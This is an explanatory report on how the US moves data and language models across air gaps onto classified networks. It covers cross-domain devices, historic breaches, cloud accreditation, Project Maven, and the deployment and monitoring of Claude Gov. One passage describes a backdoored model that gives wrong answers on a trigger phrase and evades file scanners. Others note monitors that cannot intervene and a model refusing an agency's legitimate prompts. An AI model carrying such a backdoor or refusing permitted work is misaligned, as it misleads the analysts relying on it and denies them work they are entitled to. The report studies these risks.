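Raise the Bar is the US strategy for making cross-domain solutions more secure. It applies to every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information and to those sold for export, according to *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the web page of the NSA office that runs it. Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems for secure equipment, says the standards first appeared in 2018. According to Adam, the office updates them every year to cover new threats and newly found weaknesses.

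The detailed requirements are on government-only websites, so outsiders can say more about the process than about the standards. According to Adam's briefing, the Pentagon may deploy a device only if it is on the office's approved list, known as the baseline, though the most restricted networks may follow a different approval process. Officials first confirm that they need a crossing and choose a product. They then design the configuration and, where necessary, send the device to a laboratory for security testing. Next they install it, test it again on site and judge the remaining risk. After that, it needs regular patches, inspections and a new approval each year.

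Changing an approved device can send it back to the laboratory. Adam expects a new device to take at least two to five years and cost millions of dollars. The Air Force Research Laboratory's announcement *X-ARBITOR* describes "months of rigorous" laboratory assessment before one of its own transfer devices joined the list.

The White House added pressure in January 2022 with a memorandum on national security systems. It requires defence and intelligence agencies to inventory their cross-domain solutions, according to Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity*. Green Hills Software adds that agencies must also report their progress on Raise the Bar and any lack of funding that hinders it.

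### Weights are an awkward cargo

All these devices were designed for documents, messages and database records. A language model's weights are much larger, and nobody can read them.

Model size is the smaller problem. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second one-way link can transfer that in about 13 minutes.

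Networks send data in packets, and at 1,500 bytes per packet the model needs about 667 million of them. If the link loses one in a million, about 670 packets will be missing, and the receiver cannot request them again. The sender can transmit everything twice. If losses are independent, the chance that any packet is lost both times is then about 1 in 1,500, and the transfer still takes less than half an hour. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so engineers would want more protection than this.

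The filters take longer. A scanner that reads 100 megabytes a second needs almost three hours for one terabyte. Devices also check for unusually large transfers, which can be a sign of an intrusion, so transferring a model would probably set off an alarm unless the operators had prepared for it.

The harder problem is that the device's checks cannot determine what a model's numbers will do, so they no longer serve their original purpose. A format check still helps. Some common formats for storing models can contain code that runs when someone loads the file, and the device can accept only a format that holds just numbers. It can also confirm that the file contains the right quantity of numbers in the right arrangement.

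An intruder at the supplier could train a model to give slightly wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The file would contain no forbidden words and no malicious program for a scanner to recognise. Converting it to another format wouldn't help much either. Rounding the weights would destroy a message hidden in their last digits, but the trained behaviour would probably survive, since engineers routinely round weights to save memory and the models keep working. A human reviewer who read one weight a second would need almost 32,000 years to read the file.

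Officials can check where the file came from. The supplier computes a short cryptographic fingerprint from the whole file, signs it and publishes it. If the copy on the classified side has the same fingerprint, the file is complete and nobody has altered the weights since the supplier signed them. The match is not evidence of how the model will behave. The person who admits the model is in the position of someone raising an integrity label under Biba's rules, and has to rely on trust in the supplier and on tests of the model.

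### How air gaps failed

An air gap cannot be complete in practice, because the machines behind it need new software and data. In *Birds of a Feather*, a set of Sandia slides, Bachicha (2022) lists "sneakernet", meaning people carrying discs or drives between machines, as a transfer solution alongside diodes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that anyone who passes removable media between two systems has in effect bridged the gap.

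In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm on it, agent.btz, copied itself between drives and computers and reached both classified and unclassified systems. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010), an article from the Pentagon's news service, reported that William Lynn, the deputy secretary of defense, considered this the most significant breach ever of US military computers.

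Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, found that some of the people who had cleaned up the infection were not convinced. The worm was a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk. Lynn repeated his claim to Shachtman but would not discuss the forensic evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

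If the doubters were right, the Pentagon's defences look worse, because a mediocre worm took nearly 14 months to remove. The general in charge of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer after more than a month. The Pentagon banned thumb drives and similar media from November 2008 to February 2010.

The air gap may still have limited the damage. The worm could open a backdoor for a remote server, but SIPRNet and JWICS were barely connected to the internet, so its controllers might never have known it was there. Officers who worked on the response told Shachtman it was unclear whether any information had got out.

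Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, but the worm could spread on removable drives. Once it reached its target industrial controllers, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Its makers had built in all the instructions it needed, so an air gap that blocked every outgoing message would not have stopped it.

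In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of US military and diplomatic documents, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables. She had a clearance and a legitimate SIPRNet account, so she needed no malware to copy the files. She took them off the network on writable CDs.

System high helps explain how one analyst could take so much. Everyone on SIPRNet was cleared for Secret information, and agencies had been putting more of it there since the attacks of September 2001 so that people could find it. In practice, need-to-know did little to limit what an analyst could open. The State Department responded by disconnecting its cable database from SIPRNet, which also cut off its legitimate users there.

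### Bulk and trickle

Academic researchers have also shown that hostile software on an isolated computer can sometimes signal to a nearby receiver without a network connection. The attacker generally has to get the software onto the machine first and place a receiver within range. These attacks also tend to be slow. The table compares a leak at 1,000 bits per second with the 10-gigabit link discussed above.

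| What leaves | Size | At 1,000 bits per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 128 bits | 0.13 seconds | Under a second |
| Text of a long report | 100 kilobytes | 13 minutes | Under a second |
| Contents of one CD | 700 megabytes | 65 days | Under a second |
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 250 years | 13 minutes |

Like the Orange Book's limit on covert channels, a slow route protects large secrets far better than small ones. Model weights that a thief could steal over the internet in an afternoon would take more than a lifetime to steal this way.

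The comparison holds only while the data has to leave through a slow channel. Manning avoided that channel by carrying discs out of the room, and a terabyte drive now fits in a pocket. Against insiders, an agency has to depend on searches, locked-down ports, limits on how much one account can copy, and logs that someone reads. It would need these measures with or without an air gap. Separation also does little against hostile software that someone carries in and that does its damage inside the network.

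### Copies and delay

Separate networks need separate machines, administrators and software, and the crossings between them are expensive. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that a cross-domain solution is likely to cost far more to run than other systems of similar size, and that organisations overlook costs such as secure transport and disposal, cleared staff and specialist administrators. It suggests considering an existing crossing, or a change in working practices, before building another. American officials are likewise moving from devices at individual sites to shared services, according to Adam.

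Classified networks can also become outdated. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's secret communications network to get upgrade from Booz Allen*, reported that DISA had described SIPRNet's framework as "antiquated". The agency was paying Booz Allen Hamilton to develop a "zero trust" design, which checks each request instead of trusting whoever is already inside the network. This addresses the weakness Manning exploited. The first prototype was for unclassified systems, and DISA had to extend the contract by six months, partly to include SIPRNet.

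Because each classification level has its own network, a language model has to be installed separately at each level. An agency that wants the same model on NIPRNet, SIPRNet and JWICS needs three sets of specialised processors and has to move the weights across two boundaries for each version. If the processors on SIPRNet are overloaded while those on JWICS are idle, the agency can't shift work between them.

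## 2013 to 2023: classified clouds and security approval

Until about 2013, US agencies mostly bought and ran the machines for their classified networks themselves. Over the next decade, cloud companies built isolated copies of their commercial services for Secret and Top Secret data, and agencies began renting space in them. Agencies didn't have to buy or maintain the rented hardware, but every system they ran on it still needed a security approval.

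### Amazon inside the CIA

In 2013, the CIA chose Amazon to supply the intelligence agencies with commercial cloud computing under a four-year, $600 million contract. Amazon was to build and run a version of its "existing public cloud" on the CIA's premises, according to CRN's *Amazon Files Court Complaint Over CIA Cloud Contract*. The company normally rented out computing power over the internet instead. *CIA faulted for choosing Amazon over IBM on cloud contract* (2013) reports that Amazon executives had previously argued that such "private clouds" were not really cloud services.

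IBM had bid less than Amazon for the CIA contract, and it filed a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews disputes over federal contracts. Nextgov's *Inside the IBM/Amazon protest* (2013) reported that the CIA had put Amazon's price about $54 million higher but judged that a "superior technical solution" made up for the difference. GAO upheld the protest in *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013) and recommended that the CIA reopen negotiations. Amazon sued, and the U.S. Court of Federal Claims ruled in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (2013) that reopening negotiations was unnecessary because IBM had no chance of winning the contract.

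Amazon opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and a Secret region in 2017. Agencies outside the intelligence community could use the Secret region if they had access to a Secret network and their own contract, according to Nextgov's *Classified cloud now an option for federal agencies* (2017). Microsoft followed with Azure Government Secret and, in August 2021, Azure Government Top Secret.

The Pentagon took longer to settle on a general arrangement. In 2019 it awarded Microsoft a single contract worth up to $10 billion, known as JEDI, and Amazon challenged the award in court. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and in December 2022 signed the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four companies compete for orders at every classification level, worth up to $9 billion in total. An office that wants computing power at Secret can order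 it under this contract, but only if a company has already built it and had it approved at that level.

Defence contractors also hold Secret data, and until recently they generally kept it on systems in their own buildings. Amazon opened its Secret cloud to them in July 2026, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the arms maker Northrop Grumman was the first to move classified work there.

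### What the sealed copy lacks

Microsoft says it developed its Secret cloud with "the same principles and architecture" as its commercial cloud. Programmers who know the commercial cloud can therefore work in the classified one without learning a new system, but it has fewer tools.

AWS's *DoD CC SRG*, a list of the Amazon services that the Pentagon has approved at each Impact Level, includes about 170 services approved for the public US regions and 80 for the Secret region. The 80 include Bedrock, through which customers use language models, and SageMaker, for training and running their own models. They do not include Rekognition, which identifies objects in images, or the services that transcribe speech, translate text and read scanned documents. AgentCore, for running AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by using other software), is approved up to IL5 but not at IL6.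 The AI coding tool Kiro was still awaiting an outside assessment at IL6.

The list records approvals, so it is only a rough guide to what exists. A few services are ticked for the Secret region but not for the public ones, even though customers can buy them in the public regions. An approved service may also offer less in the Secret region than in the public ones, so the tick beside Bedrock does not show which models Secret customers can use.

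New services reach the Secret region in batches. Amazon received approval from DISA when the region opened in November 2017. DISA later approved 11 more services and, in a separate round, another 10. Amazon says that members of the intelligence community had by then confirmed that it had 859 security controls in place. Customers can use a new Amazon feature in the region only after engineers install it on the classified side and officials include it in a batch. The current list of services does not give arrival dates, so outsiders cannot calculate the average delay from it.

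There is even less public information about processors, and a Secret region cannot use those in the public region. Dave Levy, who runs Amazon's public-sector cloud business, said in July 2026 that the company would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing across its government regions, adding 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. An investment that large suggests that Amazon expected demand to exceed its existing capacity, though Levy was also promoting a product.

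Even for its unclassified government cloud, Microsoft tells customers that government authorizations "might limit the breadth of Azure services and AI available." It recommends the commercial cloud, where the rules allow it, to anyone who wants the newest AI.

### How a system gets permission to run

An agency that rents space in an approved region still needs approval for whatever it puts there. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* explains that DISA authorizes the cloud, and then an official in the part of the Pentagon that will use it must authorize the particular system. This process follows the Risk Management Framework, which the Pentagon modelled on a NIST framework and began adopting in 2014. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Use of Cybersecurity Reciprocity* (2021) describes the framework's seven steps.

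Suppose a Navy maintenance office wants to run a program in a Secret region that reads engine records and predicts breakdowns.

1. The office prepares by finding out which protections it can inherit. Pentagon-wide policy already satisfies 27 controls for everyone. The data centre provides others, such as guards, door locks and temperature control.

2. It categorises the system by the harm that a failure would do. Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret expands DoD IL6 services, receives highest level information categorization* (2022) explains that national security systems get separate ratings of low, medium or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The engine program might rate high for confidentiality, because the records are Secret, but low for availability, because mechanics could manage without it for a day.

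3. The ratings determine a baseline, the minimum set of controls. The office then tailors the set to its own system.

4. Engineers put the controls in place and write down how each one works.

5. Assessors test whether the controls are present, operate as intended and produce the desired result. If something falls short, the office can list it in a plan with tasks, resources and completion dates.

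6. A senior official reads the documents, weighs the remaining risk and signs the authorization to operate. By signing, the official accepts that risk on the agency's behalf and takes responsibility for the system running.

7. The office monitors the system and its surroundings for changes that could undermine the official's judgement.

The controls cover security and privacy, so a program that predicts breakdowns badly could pass all seven steps. Somebody has to test its accuracy separately.

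A changed component can reopen the approval because the official accepted the risk of a system made of particular parts, based on tests of those parts. If the office replaces its prediction model with one trained on a newer engine, the guards and door locks stay the same, but the program's test results now describe software that the office no longer runs. The new version may need a different software library, which may have flaws or open network connections that the old one did not. Somebody has to decide whether the change is small enough for the existing authorization to cover it, and a cautious official will often ask for new tests. If a supplier releases a new model every few months, someone has to make this decision each time.

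### Why offices repeat each other's tests

Pentagon offices are supposed to reuse each other's security tests when they want the same software, a practice called reciprocity. The Pentagon's chief information officer complained in 2016 that offices were still doing redundant tests, and the inspector general's 2021 audit gives several reasons why.

Offices file their approval documents in a shared database. Since December 2017 the database has marked each new system as open to other offices by default, but an office can remove the mark if the system is classified or about to be retired. The Defense Logistics Agency removed it from all its systems, though none qualified for removal. Its officials thought their systems were unique and of no interest to anyone else. The agency also had not appointed anyone to search the database for other offices' work. The Defense Human Resources Activity had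 not appointed anyone because it was reorganising. Seven parts of the Pentagon had failed to share systems properly, and the chief information officer had left it to each of them to comply.

Both agencies corrected these faults during the audit, and auditors found that the Air Force had already cut repeated testing by using five common packages of controls. The exemption for classified systems matters more here, because a command that wants to use a model on SIPRNet may be unable to see that another command has already tested it.

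Different authorities also set their own requirements. Microsoft's Secret cloud has one approval from DISA and another under the rules for special access programmes. Microsoft also lists a third under ICD 503, the intelligence agencies' directive on information systems. Redmond Channel Partner (2021) reported that Microsoft's Top Secret cloud needed ICD 503 approval and buildings that met the physical standards of a companion directive, ICD 705. Some of this repetition is deliberate, because each authority is responsible for different secrets.

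Officials can also reuse existing approvals without enough review. According to MeriTalk, inspectors reported in 2023 that approving officials in the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps had not reviewed all the required documents for commercial clouds that were already authorized, and so might not know what risks they were accepting. The 2021 audit had criticised offices for the opposite problem, ignoring approvals granted by others. Reading every document means reciprocity saves less time than its advocates hope, though reading a test report is still much quicker than repeating the test.

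These audits do not provide a reliable figure for how long approval takes. The 2021 audit checked whether offices shared and reused documents, not how many days each authorization took, and the public version redacts the passage on how much money reuse saved. AWS makes the sales claim that its partners have cut the time AI companies need to prepare for classified approval "from over a year to just a few months", but this excludes the time the official then takes to decide.

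### Attempts to shorten the wait

In February 2022, the Pentagon's chief information officer set conditions for continuous authorization, in which an official approves a team and its way of producing software, and the team can then release new versions without a new signature each time. The team must monitor its controls constantly, be able to defend the system against attacks in real time, and build its software through an approved process. This suits software that changes weekly, but it is harder to apply to a model from an outside company because the Pentagon does not control the process that produced the model.

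Shared software pipelines are meant to save each team from building such a process itself. A pipeline is a chain of tools that assembles a program, scans it for known flaws and records the results. The Air Force's Platform One offers a pipeline to teams across the Pentagon, along with Iron Bank, a store of software components that its staff have already hardened and scanned. A team that starts with those components can use the existing evidence and concentrate on testing its own code.

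Other tools help deliver software to isolated sites. Software often downloads missing pieces from the internet during installation, which fails behind an air gap. Zarf, a free tool from Defense Unicorns, gathers a program and everything it depends on into one package that someone can carry across. Apollo, from Palantir, tracks which version each site runs and which updates its rules allow, and can return a site to the previous version if an update fails. These tools make installation quicker and more predictable, but the package still has to pass through a cross-domain solution or be carried in on a disc, and someone still has to accept the risk.

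The Pentagon tried to change the approval process in 2025. Its Software Fast Track initiative aimed to replace some of the paperwork with outside assessments, automated review and lists of the components in each product. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a successor to the Risk Management Framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which has five phases, from design to operation, and puts more emphasis on automation and reuse. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the department to make new AI models available to its users within 30 days of their public release.

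There is little independent evidence of what effect these targets and procedures have had. A fair test would compare how long similar systems took before and after a reform, including the time spent preparing documents and waiting for transfers across the air gap. It would also check whether faster approvals let more flaws through.

### Project Maven

Project Maven gave the Pentagon its first large-scale experience of keeping AI models up to date in the field. Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work set it up in April 2017 to help analysts who could not keep up with drone video. Its models drew boxes around people, vehicles and buildings on the screen, and analysts interpreted what was marked. Unlike later language models, each model learned a narrow task from examples that people had labelled by hand.

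The first models went to an undisclosed site in the Middle East in December 2017 to identify objects in video from small ScanEagle drones. They were correct about 60 per cent of the time a few days into the trial and about 80 per cent just over a week in, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), which does not describe the test behind those figures. The team refined the model six times in about eight days.

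The model needed refining because the team had trained it on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, and the new site had more scrub, animals that the video had not shown, and fewer buildings. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the project, thought the first five days in a new location were crucial for adjusting the model. The models ran on the computers that received the drones' video, so the team could install corrections where the analysts worked.

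That was hard to do on a larger scale, because the video, the people who labelled it and the people who used the models were in different places, and not everyone had the same rights to see the material. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s AI Problem Is ‘Dirty’ Data* (2019), Shanahan said his staff had to collect video tapes by hand and found that units had thrown some of the video away. Public image collections were no substitute because they lacked the smoke, haze and cloud of a war zone, and they may also have had too few images of camels.

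Maven could use only US nationals with security clearances to label its video, and never had as many as it needed. A commercial company could have had the work done cheaply abroad. Even with cleared contractors, staff had to remove some sensitive and graphic material before the contractors saw the video. Each new sensor or landscape could require another round of labelling under the same restrictions. The team tried using a model trained on ordinary camera images with infrared video, and it did not work.

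Shanahan's rule of thumb from the experience was that users became "cynical and disillusioned" if a model went six months without an update, because it no longer matched what they were seeing. He said that by 2019 Maven was updating its models much faster than a year earlier, but still far from the almost daily pace of civilian software. He also admitted that the models' accuracy had at first been about 50-50. The head of Air Combat Command had said publicly that he did not yet fully trust them.

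The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) covers contracts signed with two companies between September 2018 and February 2020, and an agreement with Carnegie Mellon University and its academic partners. Work ran in 90-day stretches, and developers delivered an improved model every six months. This pace isn't directly comparable to the earlier six refinements in eight days, because the first team was adjusting one model to one place, while the later contracts covered full rounds of development and testing. A six-month cycle left no room for delay under Shanahan's rule. If a delivery was late or had to wait for approval, users would have gone longer without an update than he thought they would tolerate.

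The inspectors found that Maven's managers supervised the contractors closely, holding weekly technical meetings and regularly checking how the models performed. But the managers had invented many of their procedures as they went along and had not formally written them down. The inspectors worried that this knowledge would be lost when staff left or the project changed hands. Maven's managers produced written procedures before the report came out.

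In 2022 the Pentagon divided Maven between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images, and its own new AI office. Shanahan, by then retired, said the transfer would show whether the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could use AI quickly and on a large scale, according to DefenseScoop's *Amid a high-stakes transition, Project Maven’s future management remains unclear* (2022).

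Maven Smart System, a platform that grew out of the project, brought in software from many companies. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that new companies could join faster when they could work in protected areas on public networks. Companies without cleared staff or classified premises can start work there. This moves more development to the less protected side of the air gap, where the Pentagon's record of protecting data is mixed. In 2020 the inspector general found that four parts of the Pentagon and two contractors had not consistently protected the data behind their AI projects.

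## 2023 to 2025: language models copied onto classified networks

The first large language models on classified networks were copies of commercial products, unlike Project Maven's models, which contractors built for the Pentagon using examples that cleared staff had labelled for one narrow task. Preparations began in 2023 or earlier, and the first installations became publicly known in 2024.

### The first copies

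Microsoft told Bloomberg News in May 2024 that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in a Top Secret cloud with no connection to the internet. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a licence to the model and ran the copy on its own machines. The work had taken 18 months. About 10,000 people in the government could in principle use the service, though the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. The public had been using GPT-4 for 14 months by then, and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-4o, the following week.

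In November 2024, Anthropic, Amazon and the data-analysis company Palantir announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 models on a Secret network, at IL6. Amazon's machines held a copy of the weights, and agency staff used the models through a platform run by Palantir. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began one of its lawsuits against the Pentagon, lists document review and rapid processing of complex data among the uses that such partnerships made possible. Anthropic also worked with the Department of Energy in 2024 to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment, and says it was the first leading AI developer to do so.

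At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, the government held the weights on its own machine. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its o-series models, which reason at length before answering, on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network that year and shares it with scientists from the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI still owned the model, so a licence could limit what the laboratory did with it, but the laboratory could run it without a cloud company.

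Outsiders cannot easily establish how many other copies there were. In March 2026 Anthropic, citing a newspaper article, described Claude as "reportedly" the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the Pentagon's classified systems, although Microsoft had announced its Top Secret copy of GPT-4 almost two years earlier. Both claims could be true, because Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy, many intelligence officers work outside the Pentagon, and few people would still have called GPT-4 a frontier model in 2026.

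### Claude Gov

Anthropic also made models, called Claude Gov, specifically for classified work. It fine-tuned them, giving a trained model further training on selected examples, and used feedback from national security agencies to decide what to change. Anthropic says these models handle classified information better, know more of the languages that matter to the agencies and are better at analysing cybersecurity data.

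Claude Gov is also less likely to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations or threats. Refusing a document marked Secret makes some sense for a public chatbot, because on the internet such a document may well be a leak. The same refusal would make a model useless on SIPRNet, where such markings are routine.

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote in Anthropic's lawsuit. Partner companies again provided the platforms, so Anthropic did not run the copies itself. Anthropic said publicly in February 2026 that the Pentagon and other national security agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

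Claude was available at IL6 by November 2024, but the government did not approve it for the less sensitive IL4 and IL5 until June 2025. Palantir's platform already had approval for Secret data, which probably allowed Claude to be added as a component. Anthropic also needed a Top Secret facility clearance, which permits a company to support classified projects, and got one after 18 months of vetting.

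Anthropic signed its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office in July 2025, at least eight months after Claude became available on a classified platform. The agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. The companies that provided the Pentagon's platforms agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, and Anthropic says the Pentagon had accepted the same limits.

### How a new model gets in

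Lin gives the fullest public description of how a supplier's model, in this case Claude, goes onto the Pentagon's national security systems. The procedure has the following steps.

1. Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or to a main contractor.

2. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate its answers. Anthropic neither carries out nor supervises these evaluations, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

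3. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work. They compare its answers with those of a baseline model and with people's answers.

4. The Pentagon approves the model for operational use.

5. The model runs as a fixed copy. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down.

6. When the Pentagon wants a newer version, Anthropic has to supply a newly trained model that replaces the old one completely, and the testing starts again.

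The last step differs from an ordinary software update. If a program rounds fuel figures incorrectly, a programmer can often find the faulty line, change it and send a small patch. A model that misreads fuel figures has no single faulty line to fix, because its behaviour depends on billions of weights acting together. The supplier has to train it further, which may alter its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

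Engineers can sometimes train a small file of extra weights instead, which would be much quicker to carry across an air gap. The old and extra weights together would still need testing as a new model. Lin's account of Claude doesn't mention this method.

A platform normally puts standing instructions before each user's prompt, such as a requirement to cite a document for every claim. Without the supplier's help, operators on the classified side can rewrite those instructions, connect the model to other software or give it different documents. Testing the model alone may therefore miss faults that appear only in the complete system.

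### What the tests can find

Small tests comparing a new model with a baseline give ambiguous results. Suppose both models summarize 200 intelligence reports that experienced analysts have also summarized. The current model leaves out an essential fact in 18 summaries and the new one in 12. That is a third fewer, but a gap that small could easily arise by chance. If the analysts left out an essential fact in 10 of their summaries, the evaluators also have to decide whether matching people is good enough.

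Rare faults are harder to find. If a model makes a certain mistake on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model makes a certain mistake on average once in a thousand prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. If the network then handles 50,000 similar prompts a day, the model will make the mistake about 50 times a day.

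The formula also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones users will write. An analyst may paste in a badly scanned table or use an abbreviation the evaluators have never seen. Repeating a prompt helps to some extent, because even a model with fixed weights chooses its words partly at random and, as Anthropic acknowledges, may answer the same question differently twice.

### Why a fixed copy does not learn

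Models learn in training, when a program shows them text and adjusts the weights to reduce their errors. In its simplest form, each adjustment is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

θ stands for all the weights, and L measures how badly the model predicted the text. ∇L(θ) gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest, so the program changes them by a small step, scaled by η, in the opposite direction. It repeats this a huge number of times.

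When someone uses the finished model, the computer runs only the prediction. It uses the prompt and the weights θ to calculate how likely each possible next piece of text is, chooses one and repeats the process. The computer reads the weights from memory and never changes them, so an analyst could paste a war plan into a fixed copy every morning for a year without altering its weights.

Chatbots seem to remember what users told them earlier because the software sends the conversation so far to the model with each new question. Once the software stops sending that text, the model has no record of it, though the platform may still have the conversation in its logs.

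Fixed weights help enforce need-to-know. If a model learned from everyone's questions, a compartmented fact that one officer typed could turn up in an answer to another officer who had no right to see it. Microsoft gave a similar reason in 2024 for preventing its Top Secret copy of GPT-4 from learning from the files and questions it received.

In the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, a March 2026 memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Claude might "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. Lin accepted the company's evidence that an installed model cannot degrade by itself. But a model can lose accuracy even if no one introduces new data, because the world changes while its weights stay the same. Engineers also call this "drift," and Shanahan saw it in Maven's models.

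### Retrieval

A fixed copy of a model can still use a report that arrived this morning if somebody puts the report in the prompt, but doing this by hand soon becomes impractical. The Claude 3 models could take in about 500 pages at once, so an office with 100,000 ten-page reports has roughly 2,000 times more text than fits in a prompt. Retrieval systems automatically find the few relevant passages and add them to the prompt.

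Suppose an officer asks which pier at a port can take a large tanker.

1. Before anyone asks a question, software divides the office's reports into passages of a few paragraphs. A second, smaller model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar numbers.

2. The same small model turns the officer's question into an embedding.

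3. The software looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, considering only documents that the officer may read.

4. It puts the best few passages in the prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them.

5. The language model writes an answer, ideally naming the report that each fact came from.

A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If both have a length of one, the software multiplies each number in one embedding by the matching number in the other and adds the results. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (0.8, 0.6), a passage on pier depths at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and a passage on canteen contracts at (0, 1) scores 0.6, so the software picks the passage on pier depths.

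This arrangement lets a system with old weights use new information. Staff can add a report in the morning and ask about it in the afternoon without replacing the model or sending anything to the supplier. They can also withdraw a report by deleting its passages and embeddings. Removing information that a model learned in training is much harder, which is one difficulty with later proposals to train models on secret data.

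The embeddings come from classified text and can reveal something about it, so they have to stay on the classified side too. Someone also has to carry in and approve the small model that makes them. If the office replaces that model, the software has to process every report again, because embeddings from different models are not comparable.

Retrieval does not improve the language model's skills. If Claude reads naval abbreviations poorly, retrieving more naval reports will not fix that, although adding a glossary to the prompt might help. The search can also miss a relevant report, for example because the report calls the pier by a local name and scores too low to be retrieved. The model will then answer without it. An officer who checks the cited reports would see that each one supports the answer, but would not know that a better one was missing.

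### Which safeguards cross the gap

Lin describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude and explains what remains of them in the version for the Pentagon.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic also trains this model, but it is less likely to refuse military and intelligence work |
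| Live safeguards | Programs detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores for prompts; it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | Customers agree to a long list of forbidden uses | Fewer uses are off limits, but the policy still forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare; Anthropic can enforce it only as a contract |

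The effects of training carry over most completely to an air-gapped network because they are in the model's weights. But the supplier has to choose those effects before handing the model over and cannot correct a bad choice on the installed copy. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a related problem in 2025, when a Claude model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic says it worked promptly with the agency, which was using the ordinary commercial product, and its partners to make the model usable. On a classified network, a similar mistake could last until the next model arrived, unless staff there found a way around it.

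Training also complicates the claim that Anthropic has no technical way to enforce its policy, because a model can refuse a request even if the user's contract allows it. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that appeals judges in a separate case relied on the company's own admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Lin's narrower point was that once Claude is installed, Anthropic cannot detect violations of the policy or step in.

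Live safeguards lose the most effectiveness on a classified network. Suppose the monitor gives one analyst's prompts very high risk scores forty times in a week. On the public service, Anthropic might investigate or close the account, but on SIPRNet the scores stay in a record on that network and the model keeps answering. A Pentagon or contractor official could read the record and act, but Lin does not name anyone who has that job. Anthropic also cannot check whether the scores are accurate. They might reflect misuse, or a monitor designed for the public might be reacting badly to routine military language.

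The usage policy for the Pentagon's platforms permits analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. To enforce the two bans that remain, Anthropic would first have to learn of a breach from a user, a contractor or the press. It could then complain, sue or refuse to supply another model, while the installed copy kept running. Even asking about Claude's use could damage Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon. After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, the Pentagon cited the question among its reasons for distrusting the company.

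### Whose account this is

Most of this description comes from written declarations by two Anthropic executives, its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The company needed to convince the court that it could not interfere with Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so it had a strong incentive to stress how little access it had. Lin accepted the evidence because the government submitted nothing to rebut it.

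The government, by contrast, claimed in Michael's memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In a filing that month, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government argued that the company could do so "either before or during" operations. The Pentagon's official record, including the memorandum, did not explain how, technically, Anthropic would reach a running copy.

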